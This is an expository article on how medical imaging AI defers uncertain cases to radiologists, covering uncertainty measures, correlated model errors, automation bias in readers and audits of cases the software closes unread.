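In the test, the strategy missed one screen-detected cancer, a DCIS visible as calcifications in a 52-year-old woman. One radiologist had scored the breast 1 (negative) and the other 4 (suspicious). After arbitration, she was sent for further tests. The AI would have cleared her with an uncertainty value of 0.57, low enough to count as certain.

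Ordinary screening found this cancer because two people disagreed. The AI strategy would have replaced that check with an uncertainty measure that did not flag the case. By contrast, RSNA shows two invasive cancers that both radiologists had flagged and that the AI would have missed on its own. The AI marked both predictions as uncertain (0.86 and 0.98), so radiologists would have read them. Three cases cannot establish how often human disagreement and AI uncertainty differ, but they show that one cannot substitute for the other.

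The value of 0.57 also shows that the strategy's definition of "certain" was loose. If the figure is in bits, it corresponds to a probability of malignancy of about 13% for the most suspicious region, although the network's probabilities may not be well calibrated, so the woman's true risk may have been different. The team chose its threshold to send as few examinations as possible to radiologists while keeping overall results steady, and such a threshold can count a prediction as certain even when the AI's own probability of cancer is well above zero.

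One miss in about 20,000 examinations is few, and double reading misses cancers too. The result supports a trial more than immediate adoption. Verboom said in an interview with AJMC (2025) that the figures probably would not carry over directly to countries with single reading, such as the United States. The next step is a prospective study of 84,000 Dutch women, as senior author Sechopoulos told Hall (2025), in *Reducing Mammography Workload by Nearly 40 Percent?*

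### How many errors deferral catches

Other kinds of image allow a more direct count because every case has a reference diagnosis that does not depend on who reviewed it. The brain tumour figures below come from the accuracy Sharma reports before and after deferral. The chest X-ray figures come from *SpatialUQ* (2026), which tests an uncertainty score on a standard image classifier. The last row repeats the earlier finding on pathologists who wanted a second opinion.

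| Test | Share of cases deferred | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 5% | about 50% |
| Breast ultrasound | 10% | 29% |
| Breast ultrasound | 20% | 54% |
| Chest X-rays | 4% | 10% |
| Chest X-rays | about 15% | 30% |
| Pathologists' own doubts, breast biopsies | 36% | about 53% |

All of these methods beat random selection, but by widely varying margins. Deferring a random 5% of cases would catch about 5% of the errors. In the brain tumour test, the deferred 5% contained about ten times as many. For chest X-rays, the ratio to random selection was between 2 and 2.5.

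The brain tumour result probably overstates how well deferral by uncertainty works in general. The classifier was already right on 96% of images, and most of its errors confused two tumour types, so its uncertainty was concentrated in that one distinction. The images came from a public collection with many near-duplicates, and accuracy was 98.9% before Sharma prevented copies of the same image from appearing in both the training and test sets. A classifier with more varied errors, such as one that reads chest X-rays, is harder to check by deferring its uncertain cases.

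The comparison between the AI and the pathologists is rough, because the pathologists' slides included many borderline cases. Still, the 20% of patients that the ultrasound AI deferred accounted for as large a share of its errors as the 36% of readings on which the pathologists wanted help did of theirs. The AI's uncertainty therefore seems at least as useful as a doctor's for choosing which cases to defer.

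Deferring more cases catches more errors, but a smaller share of the deferred cases are errors. When the share of chest X-rays deferred rose from 4% to about 15%, the share of deferred images on which the model had failed fell from 59% to 51%. Even then, 70% of the failures were among the images that were not deferred.

### When a model states its own confidence

A tumour detector usually gives a probability, but a hospital using a general-purpose model may have only the confidence the model states with its answer. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested eight freely available models of this kind on brain MRI. Each model was given one image slice at a time and reported whether the slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, along with its confidence. The test used 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682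 from healthy volunteers.

For each model, the team tried every possible confidence threshold to find one that kept errors among the accepted answers at or below 5%. No model had such a threshold on the glioma patients. With a limit of 10%, the team could accept Gemma-4-12B's answers on 24.4% of the slices, but each of the other models' answers on at most 2.5%. The team chose the thresholds after seeing the correct answers, so a threshold chosen in advance would probably do worse.

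Gemma-4-12B failed because its stated confidence mainly reflected which answer it had given. When it answered "yes", its average confidence was 96.9% if it was right and 97.0% if it was wrong. When it answered "no", the average was 90.5% either way. For a target of 20% errors, accepting every "yes" and ignoring confidence would have covered 52% of the slices, slightly more than the 48% covered by the best confidence threshold.

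The same confidence can come with different error rates in different groups of patients. About 70% of the glioma patients' slices showed an abnormality, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices were abnormal and the model behaved the same way, then out of 1,000 slices it would answer "yes" for about 62 of the 100 abnormal ones and about 268 of the 900 normal ones. About 81% of its "yes" answers would then be wrong, but its confidence in them would still be around 97%.

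Testing only on healthy people would be even more misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another of the models, was wrong on fewer than 20% of the volunteers' slices without deferring any, but it recognised only 4% of the abnormal slices from glioma patients. Stated confidence also did little to identify the hardest cases. One model recognised the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence was 96% for the largest and 95% for the smallest.

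These models were fairly small, and stronger ones might do better. Some treated brains also show changes that may be missing from the reference labels. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also note that estimates taken from a model's internal workings have often been safer than its stated confidence. Their results are therefore evidence against using stated confidence without testing it first, but not against all uncertainty estimates for such models.

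An alternative is to ask the same model the same question several times, since an uncertain model may change its answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 34 language models and 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. Confidence, measured by how consistently a model repeated its answer, averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for the dangerous ones.

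Dangerous errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and two thirds of them had a confidence of at least 80%. A hospital that deferred only answers below that level would have missed most of the dangerous errors. When the models also received a short explanation written by a doctor who knew the correct answer, dangerous errors fell to 2.6%, but the models' confidence was still high for more than half of the rest.

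### When several models make the same error

A hospital could use several different AI models and defer a case whenever they disagree. As with two human readers, this check misses the errors that all the models share.

Wind and colleagues put the models into four groups of three. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the questions. If each model had independently erred on 20% of the questions, all three would have been wrong together on only 0.8%, and would have chosen the same wrong answer even less often.

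When every model was given the same retrieved reference text, the models still gave a unanimous wrong answer on an average of 6.5% of questions. In one group of three large models, the majority answer was wrong on 13.0% of questions, and all three models chose the same wrong answer on 9.0%. Deferring every question on which the models disagreed would have left about two thirds of that group's errors in place.

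*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside medicine. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, which suggests that disagreement between models may become a weaker warning of error as models improve.

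Agreement between models is still useful evidence, but far from proof. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3, were right on 91.3% of the diagnoses they agreed on in one dataset and 77.6% in another. A check that approved every case where the two models agreed would therefore have approved a wrong diagnosis in about 9% of those cases in the first dataset and 22% in the second.

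Most of these results come from text questions, and models that judge images may share fewer errors or more. Results from digital pathology are more encouraging. Tchokponhoue and colleagues combined five image models that different developers had trained on different collections of slides, and tested them on grading the severity of cancer in prostate biopsies and detecting the spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes. On the prostate slides, the error rate among retained cases fell steadily as the system deferred more of the slides with high entropy. When a wrongly graded slide was paired at random with a correctly graded one, the wrongly graded slide had the higher entropy about 83% of the time.

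The team also trained the final stages of the five models to agree with each other, which improved the prostate grading. But models trained to agree may agree on a wrong answer, which could weaken the uncertainty estimate, and Tchokponhoue and colleagues acknowledge this risk with too much alignment. When they trained on one collection of lymph node slides and tested on another, the version with less alignment was best at separating right from wrong predictions.

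Doctors share errors too. In the Norwegian screening data, the correlation between two readers' misses was up to about 0.5. But disagreement among doctors can have different causes from disagreement among models. Two radiologists have trained on different patients, and they disagree mostly where the image is hard to judge. Versions of one model trained on the same images have the same gaps in what they have learned. If those images included few examples of a rare cancer, all the versions may miss it with equal confidence, while a radiologist who has seen a case may recognise it.

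### Unfamiliar images

An uncertainty estimate would be most valuable when a case is unfamiliar to the AI, such as a scan from a different scanner or an unusual disease. It is also most likely to fail on such cases, because developers choose the threshold using familiar ones. Many studies do not test this. Sharma planned to check whether entropy rises on unfamiliar images but had no suitable images, so the brain tumour results apply only to images from the same collection.

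The ultrasound study by Nazarov and colleagues offers a mild test, with all the scanners at one institution. They set a threshold meant to retain 90% of patients on some scanners and applied it to patients scanned on another. The AI retained between 92.5% and 95.9%, so it deferred fewer patients than planned on the unfamiliar equipment. Patients may have differed between scanners, so the study cannot show that the scanners themselves caused the lower deferral rate.

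A larger change can remove the benefit entirely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested image models on satellite pictures, rather than medical images, and made the pictures progressively less like the training data. On familiar pictures, deferring the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. As the changes became more severe, the improvement fell to zero. For the most overconfident models, deferral lowered accuracy on the rest because it removed more correct predictions than a random selection would have.

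The pathology results show that this doesn't always happen. When Tchokponhoue and colleagues moved their models from one collection of lymph node slides to another, entropy still separated right from wrong predictions about as well as it had on the familiar prostate slides. Both lymph node collections showed the same tissue and disease, however, so a hospital can't assume that the result would hold for a tumour type absent from the training slides.

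Some developers add a separate detector for unfamiliar images. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) notes that such detectors can catch some changes but may confuse a difficult familiar case with an unfamiliar one. That confusion does little harm when deferring cases, since a person should probably see both. The error is more serious when the detector misses an unfamiliar image and the AI also gives a confident answer.

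### Learning when a person would do better

Deferring the AI's most uncertain cases to doctors reduces errors only if doctors do better than the AI on those cases. If both are wrong on 30% of them, deferral adds work without reducing errors. If, in another group, the AI is wrong on 5% of cases and doctors on 1%, deferral would help even though the AI's uncertainty appears low.

An early approach was to predict which cases doctors would disagree about. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu and colleagues (2019) used retinal photographs that several doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease, and trained a model to predict disagreement from the photograph alone. This worked better than training a model to diagnose the disease and then deriving uncertainty from its probabilities.

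The method finds cases that could benefit from more than one human opinion, whichever AI a hospital uses. It needs several doctors' opinions on each training image, which most hospitals don't have. It also learns from disagreement between those doctors, so it couldn't distinguish a disease that doctors consistently overlook from an easy, healthy case.

Another approach is to train the AI to choose between answering and deferring. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues trace the idea of letting a classifier refuse to answer to work by Chow in 1970. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021) describes a simple version. A network that chooses between two diagnoses gets a third output, "defer", and is penalised during training for using it. A larger penalty leads to fewer deferrals. The 2021 method also takes into account the uncertainty of the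 AI's predictions, which earlier versions ignored.

CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, applied this idea to existing medical AI systems in 2023. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the final diagnosis. From these, it learns at which scores the clinicians were more reliable than the AI, and it defers new cases with those scores to clinicians. On old British mammograms, CoDoC produced fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration, without missing more cancers.

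CoDoC can correct a pattern of errors at a particular score, even one where the AI seems confident. But it treats all cases with the same score alike, so it can't defer the case of one woman with cancer without also deferring thousands of others with the same low score. It also learns from particular doctors and patients. If the hospital hires less experienced readers, or the patients become healthier, the scores at which a doctor does better than the AI will change.

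Later researchers, including Verboom's team and Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, have increasingly asked how many cases a hospital could automate at a fixed error rate. Answering this still requires human decisions for comparison. Once the AI starts deciding its confident cases alone, the hospital no longer records what a doctor would have said about them, so it can't tell if doctors have become more accurate than the AI on those cases.

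## How reviewers behave when AI selects their cases

How much deferral helps depends on how well people judge the deferred cases, and their judgement may change when they know that a machine has chosen the case or already answered it. Experiments show that the change can be large. Without AI, experienced English readers found 71% of a group of cancers that an AI had missed, but they found only 39% when the AI's output was on the screen.

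### When the AI's answer is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch's team tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a BI-RADS category beside each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

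| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. To separate the two, researchers need to know how the same people read the same images without AI.

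In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues at Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten NHS screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's commercial software, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The team deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 in which it missed the cancer and 14 in which it marked a healthy woman.

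Median sensitivity for the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%. Specificity for the 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39%, even though the AI had falsely marked their images. A mammogram reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The AI had placed three marks on a healthy woman's images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall unaided, but only two did with the AI. The study counts a low-scoring mark as a false positive, but a reader may find the low score reassuring. If so, the AI made readers less willing to recall women in both groups.

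On the cancers that the AI had missed, eye tracking recorded 0.44 fixations per second when readers used AI, compared with 0.47 without it. According to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib's team attributes the readers' misses to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found unaided. They probably looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. The study was also small, and everyone read without AI first, so other changes between the two rounds could have contributed.

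Experience seems to protect readers better against false AI marks than against missing ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI had marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. An expert can reject a false mark by examining that spot, but has to search the whole image to find what the AI missed.

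The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than it would be in routine screening, but they may still be a useful guide to how doctors review deferred cases, because a deferral rule selects the cases on which the AI is least reliable. In the Brazilian ultrasound study, the AI was wrong on 27 of the 80 patients it deferred first (34%). A doctor who saw its answers for those patients would have seen errors about as often as Dratsch's radiologists did (12 in 40, or 30%).

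### Second readers who follow an AI

People can also reject a machine's correct answers, as British arbitrators did with many of the AI's flags. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how second readers treat an AI and a colleague. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women. A random half of each radiologist's cases came with marks from an AI, and the other half came with marks from one of five human first readers. All the marks were plain boxes, and the second readers learned who had made them in only a random half of the cases. The second readers made the final decision.

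| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the first reader alone | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Specificity of the first reader alone | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Sensitivity of the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity of the final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |

(The study's abstract presents 85.2% and 79.5% as the AI's own results, but the results section gives them as the final decisions.)

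The second readers dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and none from the radiologists. Each half of the experiment included roughly 180 readings of a breast with cancer, so the dismissals lowered sensitivity by about 7 percentage points, more than the gap between 85.2% and 90.7%. In six of the 13, the second reader did not know that the marks came from an AI, so prejudice against machines cannot fully explain the dismissals. The AI also marked nearly twice as many healthy breasts as the human first readers did, and a reader who has just rejected several false marks may be quicker to reject a true one.

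Sossavi and colleagues also calculated that, after accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when an AI had read first as when a colleague had. They take this as a sign that people scrutinise an AI's opinion more closely, but the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on large, benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. The evidence for telling second readers who made the first reading is stronger, because the study randomised who was told. Second readers corrected the first reader's errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew this, and 13.6% when they did not.

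The sample was heavily enriched with cancer (85 of 220 women), which limits what the 85.2% and 90.7% can show. Screening had found all of these women's cancers, so the sample contained none of the interval cancers on which an AI might help most. With so few cancers, the gap in sensitivity could also be due to chance.

When the team reweighted its results to a population in which 0.6% have cancer, the recall rates were 20.8% after an AI and 16.8% after a radiologist, several times what the NHS accepts. Reweighting changes how much each case counts, but not the decisions, which reviewers made while seeing cancers much more often than they would in screening and without earlier mammograms for comparison.

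### Rare cancers and cancer-rich queues

People miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe's team in which people searching for an object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did. Researchers propose that this happens because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target.

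Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working American clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. False alarms were more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), although chance could explain that difference.

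The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. The researchers could not avoid this problem, because radiologists in a real screening clinic would notice if half of their patients had cancer.

When an AI selects the most suspicious cases, cancer is more common in the resulting queue. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested an extreme version of such a queue, using old mammograms from 379 Swedish women who had cancer and 379 who did not. Three radiologists double-read the mammograms and discussed the cases either reader flagged, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

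| | Cancers recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Cancer-rich list, no AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Cancer-rich list, AI shown | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

Nobody told the radiologists how common cancer was. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed and unknowingly lowered their threshold for recall. The radiologists also lacked the earlier mammograms that the original readers could normally consult, which may explain part of the rise in false alarms.

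Whether such a shift is harmful depends on how common cancer is in the queue. If it occurred in full among 1,000 women, 6 of whom had cancer, readers would find about one more cancer and recall about 310 more healthy women. Among 1,000 women with the highest AI score in Sweden's MASAI trial, 72 of whom had cancer, they would find about 14 more cancers and recall about 290 more healthy women. That is about 20 false alarms for each additional cancer found, compared with 260 in the first group, so it makes sense for readers to lower their threshold somewhat when cancer is more common in the queue. In MASAI, radiologists knew each woman's score, and the AI group had almost the same number of false alarms as the control group. Any real shift must therefore have been much smaller or offset by fewer false alarms among women with low scores.

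Readers may also become less watchful with the remaining cases. Cancer was very rare among women with low AI risk scores in the MASAI trial, and a radiologist who knows this has good reason to expect a normal scan. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues predict lower sensitivity in low-risk queues, and the German PRAIM study provides weak evidence of this.

Deferring cases because the AI is uncertain does not necessarily change how common cancer is among the cases readers see. In the Dutch deferral test, cancer was about as common in the deferred examinations as in the others. Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that even removing half of all cases, all cancer-free, would raise a typical North American cancer rate only from 0.4% to 0.8%. He suspects that readers might still behave as if the rate were much higher. A service could reduce this risk by telling readers how many of their deferred cases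 usually turn out to be cancer.

### Whether fatigue explains the misses

If reviewers miss cancers because their attention fades, a service could shorten their sessions or reorder their cases. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested reordering in CO-OPS, a randomised trial at 46 English screening centres. English readers work through mammograms in batches, which had a median of 35 women in the trial. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders, with one starting where the other ended. If attention fades during a batch, opposite orders should mean that at least one reader is fresh for most women.

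| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision, so copying between readers does not explain it.

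The trial also found that the first reader's cancer detection rate was practically the same at the first case of a batch and the fortieth, but the share of women that reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. That is a drop of 18 women per 1,000, while only about 3 per 1,000 develop an interval cancer, so most of the extra early recalls must have been false alarms. Readers seem to start a batch too cautiously and become less cautious after a run of normal mammograms. Like the cancer-rich list, this suggests that a reader's threshold depends on the preceding cases.

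CO-OPS is strong evidence that fatigue within an ordinary batch explains few missed cancers. It does not rule out fatigue over longer periods, because a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes and the team did not record breaks or working hours. A queue of deferred cases could also be more tiring, since it replaces mostly easy images with hard ones. No trial of similar size has tested reading order or session length in such a queue.

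### Telling readers when to rely on themselves

Software could reduce automation bias by warning readers when its answer is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes such a system, which Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, presented at RSNA's 2026 meeting. The system sorts mammograms into three zones. The AI's positive answers are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its negative answers are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the system advises radiologists to use their own judgement.

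| | Unassisted | Standard AI | AI with the three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% (or 93%) |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Hall's article gives the sensitivity as 93% in its summary and 95% in its main text. The other figures fit 95% better. Negative predictive value, the share of women passed as normal who do not have cancer, depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common cancer is. If all three methods had the same mix of cases, a sensitivity of 93% would require a specificity about 60% higher than unassisted readers had to produce the reported values, and 95% would require one about 16% higher. The article reports that specificity did not differ significantly.

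Either figure would be a large gain, but the test was very different from ordinary screening. An unassisted negative predictive value of 66% means that about a third of the women whom readers passed as normal had cancer. The area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate cancers from healthy cases whatever their threshold for recall, did not change significantly. The zones may therefore have made readers more willing to recall women without making them better at recognising cancer. Bahl calls for larger reader studies.

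The rule-out zone also carries a risk, because labeling a negative AI result as reliable gives readers another reason to accept it when the AI is confident but wrong. The cancer that the Dutch AI strategy missed would have been such a case. A fair test of the zones would measure how often readers found cancers that the software had wrongly placed in the rule-out zone.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, can also help readers judge its answer. In an experiment with manipulated cases, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heatmaps cut automation bias among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%. With heatmaps, the most experienced group still made a biased decision in about one manipulated case in six.

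### Showing or hiding the AI's answer

When the AI defers a case, the service must decide whether to show the reader the AI's answer. The better choice depends on how often that answer is wrong. As a made-up example, suppose a reader working alone errs on 20% of cases, but with the AI's answer on the screen errs on 10% of the cases the AI got right and 50% of those it got wrong. The table applies these rates to two groups of 80 cases. The second group has as many AI errors as there were among the deferred ultrasound patients.

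| Errors in 80 cases | AI wrong on 8 | AI wrong on 27 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 8 | 27 |
| Person decides, answer hidden | 16 | 16 |
| Person decides, answer shown | 11 | 19 |

In the first group, the service should not defer the cases. In the second, deferral helps, and it helps more if the reader cannot see the AI's answer. With these rates, showing the answer reduces the reader's errors only if the AI is wrong on fewer than a quarter of the deferred cases. Hiding the answer is therefore likely to be better when the service defers only the most doubtful cases, while showing it may be better when the service defers half of all cases.

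AI often helps reviewers, which is the argument for showing them its answer. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists were more accurate with AI and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That narrower focus would be harmful if the AI had not marked the cancer. The benefit may be greater for less specialised readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* mentions a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

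Hiding the AI's answer keeps the reviewer's judgement independent, which is also why services blind second readers to the first reading. It also lets the hospital compare reviewers with the AI on the deferred cases, which it must do to know whether deferral is working. But if the reviewer overlooks a cancer that the AI has found, hiding the AI's marks means the finding goes unused.

A third option is to record the reader's own decision and then reveal the AI's answer. Kunar compared this with showing the AI's marks from the start. Untrained volunteers searched mammograms for tumours, which appeared in a tenth of the images. The marks showed the right place for 60% of the tumours and a wrong place for 20%, and were absent for the rest. Volunteers missed fewer tumours overall when they had to search before seeing the marks, without raising more false alarms. When Kunar let volunteers choose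 whether to see the marks, they chose to see them on only 34% of images, so a service that wants readers to use the AI's answer should not make seeing it optional.

Trained radiologists might respond differently, and searching first also has a weakness. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow's team in which people covered less of the image on their first search if they knew that computer marks would follow. Readers may rely on the coming answer to catch what they miss. Still, recording a decision before revealing the AI's answer seems the best default for deferred cases, because it preserves an independent opinion and lets the reader correct a miss afterward. The hospital can also see which decisions readers changed after seeing the AI's answer and use follow-up to check whether those changes were right.

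A reader who opens a list of cases with high suspicion scores knows that the AI rated every one suspicious, even if its marks and scores are hidden. To avoid this, a service could mix deferred cases with ordinary ones and leave them unlabelled, which would also keep the proportion of cancers in the list from getting too high. This adds reading unless people were going to read the ordinary cases anyway.

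## Checking the cases no human reviews

When software closes cases as normal and nobody looks at the images, a service can search for missed cancers by having people read a random sample of those cases or by linking the cases to later diagnoses. People can read a random sample within weeks, but it contains very few cancers. Linking cases to later diagnoses finds many more but takes years.

### How unseen errors flatter the AI

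Verification bias arises when the result under study determines which patients get the test that settles whether they are ill. In breast screening, only recalled women get further tests, so the service counts everyone else as healthy until it learns otherwise.

The British study of Google's system by Kelly and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Its published percentages imply these counts:

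| When the cancer was found | Cancers | AI flagged | AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 876 | 800 | 76 |
| Between screens | 336 | 84 | 252 |
| At the next screen | 789 | 198 | 591 |
| Total | 2,001 | 1,082 | 919 |

The AI's sensitivity is 91.3% if only the cancers in the first row count and 54.1% if those in all three rows do. The 91.3% could be calculated at the time only because people read every mammogram and found the 76 cancers the AI missed. A service that relied on the AI alone would at first have recorded no missed cancers and a sensitivity of 100%. The 54.1% understates how well the AI reads mammograms, because many of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the original screen.

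Deferral makes the bias worse because doctors correct the AI only on the cases it defers. In the Brazilian ultrasound study, the AI was wrong on 27 of the 80 patients it deferred first (34%) and on 67 of the 731 it kept (9%). A hospital using that rule would soon have learned of the 27 errors but might never have connected the other 67 with the AI. It also could not have estimated the error rate in the kept cases from the deferred ones, because the two rates were so different.

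### What a random audit can find

In the AI group of Germany's PRAIM study, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them, and 20 of the women were diagnosed with cancer after a consensus conference. If radiologists had read only a random 5% of these examinations, or about 7,700, the sample would have included one of the 20 cancers on average, with a 36% chance of including none.

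An audit of this size could not reliably detect a doubling of the miss rate. If the service investigated whenever the audit found two or more cancers, it would raise a false alarm 26% of the time when the whole group contained 20 missed cancers, and it would detect a doubling to 40 only 60% of the time.

A clean audit does at least put an upper limit on the miss rate. If a share p of closed cases contains a missed cancer, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Statisticians usually take as the 95% upper limit the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

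e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = 3.0 and p = 3/n

By the "rule of three", a service needs about 30,000 readings without a single miss to show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 33 to 48 seconds each, those readings would take 275 to 400 hours. For comparison, clear reading errors in England lead to about 2 interval cancers per 10,000 women screened.

| Missed cancers in the audit | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Readings needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
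|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The audit is also likely to find at least one cancer unless the true rate is well below the limit. At PRAIM's rate of 1.3 per 10,000, a sample of 30,000 would contain about four cancers. Even at a rate of 1 in 30,000, the sample would contain at least one cancer nearly two thirds of the time.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every missed cancer. If the auditor recognises only half, the service needs twice as many readings for the same limit. Auditors would look for roughly one cancer in 8,000 examinations, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. A service could mix in old mammograms with known cancers, as Evans's team did in an American clinic, to keep auditors alert and measure how many cancers they recognise.

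Small audits are much better at detecting large failures. If a fault made the AI close cases in which 5 women per 1,000 had cancer, 600 readings would include at least one of those cancers 95% of the time. Audits can also be smaller where errors are common. By the rule of three, a hospital that only needs to show an error rate below 1% can do so with 300 readings that find no errors.

Auditors' disagreements with the AI give a faster but weaker signal. PRAIM's radiologists sent 8,032 of the normal-tagged examinations (5.2%) to consensus, so auditing 5% of normal-tagged examinations would produce about 400 disagreements. If the share sent to consensus rose to 6%, the service could be fairly confident that something had changed. But it would not know whether the AI was missing more cancers, because only one in 400 of the disputed examinations led to a cancer diagnosis.

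A service could also sample more heavily from cases that barely counted as normal, where misses are probably more common. It would still need some cases from the whole range of scores, because a missed abnormality can have a very low score.

### Waiting for later diagnoses

Follow-up covers every closed case and does not depend on an auditor recognising the cancer. Of the cancers the AI missed in Kelly's study, human readers found 76 at the original screen, and 843 surfaced later. An audit by equally skilled readers would have found mainly cancers like the 76.

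However, more cancers do not guarantee a clearer answer. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of PRAIM's normal-tagged women developed an interval cancer even though radiologists had read their images. That would be about 155 cancers, and chance would typically move the total by about 12 in either direction. If nobody had read the images and all 20 cancers found at screening had instead surfaced as interval cancers, the total would be about 175, an increase the service could easily mistake for chance variation.

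Specialists can learn more from the same diagnoses by reviewing the earlier mammograms, as they already do for interval cancers in England. For a case that the AI closed, this would be the first time a person had looked at the screening images. Reviewing about 175 sets of images could identify most of the 20 visible cancers, while the 5% audit would need 7,700 readings to find one. Hindsight would make some cancers look more obvious than they had been. A service could also keep two readers for a random tenth of the women whose mammograms the AI tagged as normal, as a comparison group for the interval cancer rate.

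The main drawback of follow-up is the delay. By the time a service has identified the interval cancers from one round of screening, the supplier may have replaced the software. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that members worry about unannounced updates, and calls for the regulator to review any significant change to a model. Incomplete records can also make the AI look safer than it is, because a cancer diagnosed elsewhere may never be reported to the screening service.

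Follow-up is even harder outside screening. If an AI wrongly clears a patient's chest X-ray, the patient may go to another hospital, and no later examination is scheduled where someone would find the error.

### A statistical limit on dismissed cancers

Developers can also try to limit the risk before anyone uses the software. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train an AI to dismiss mammograms from human review and then calculate an upper limit on the cancer rate among those it dismisses.

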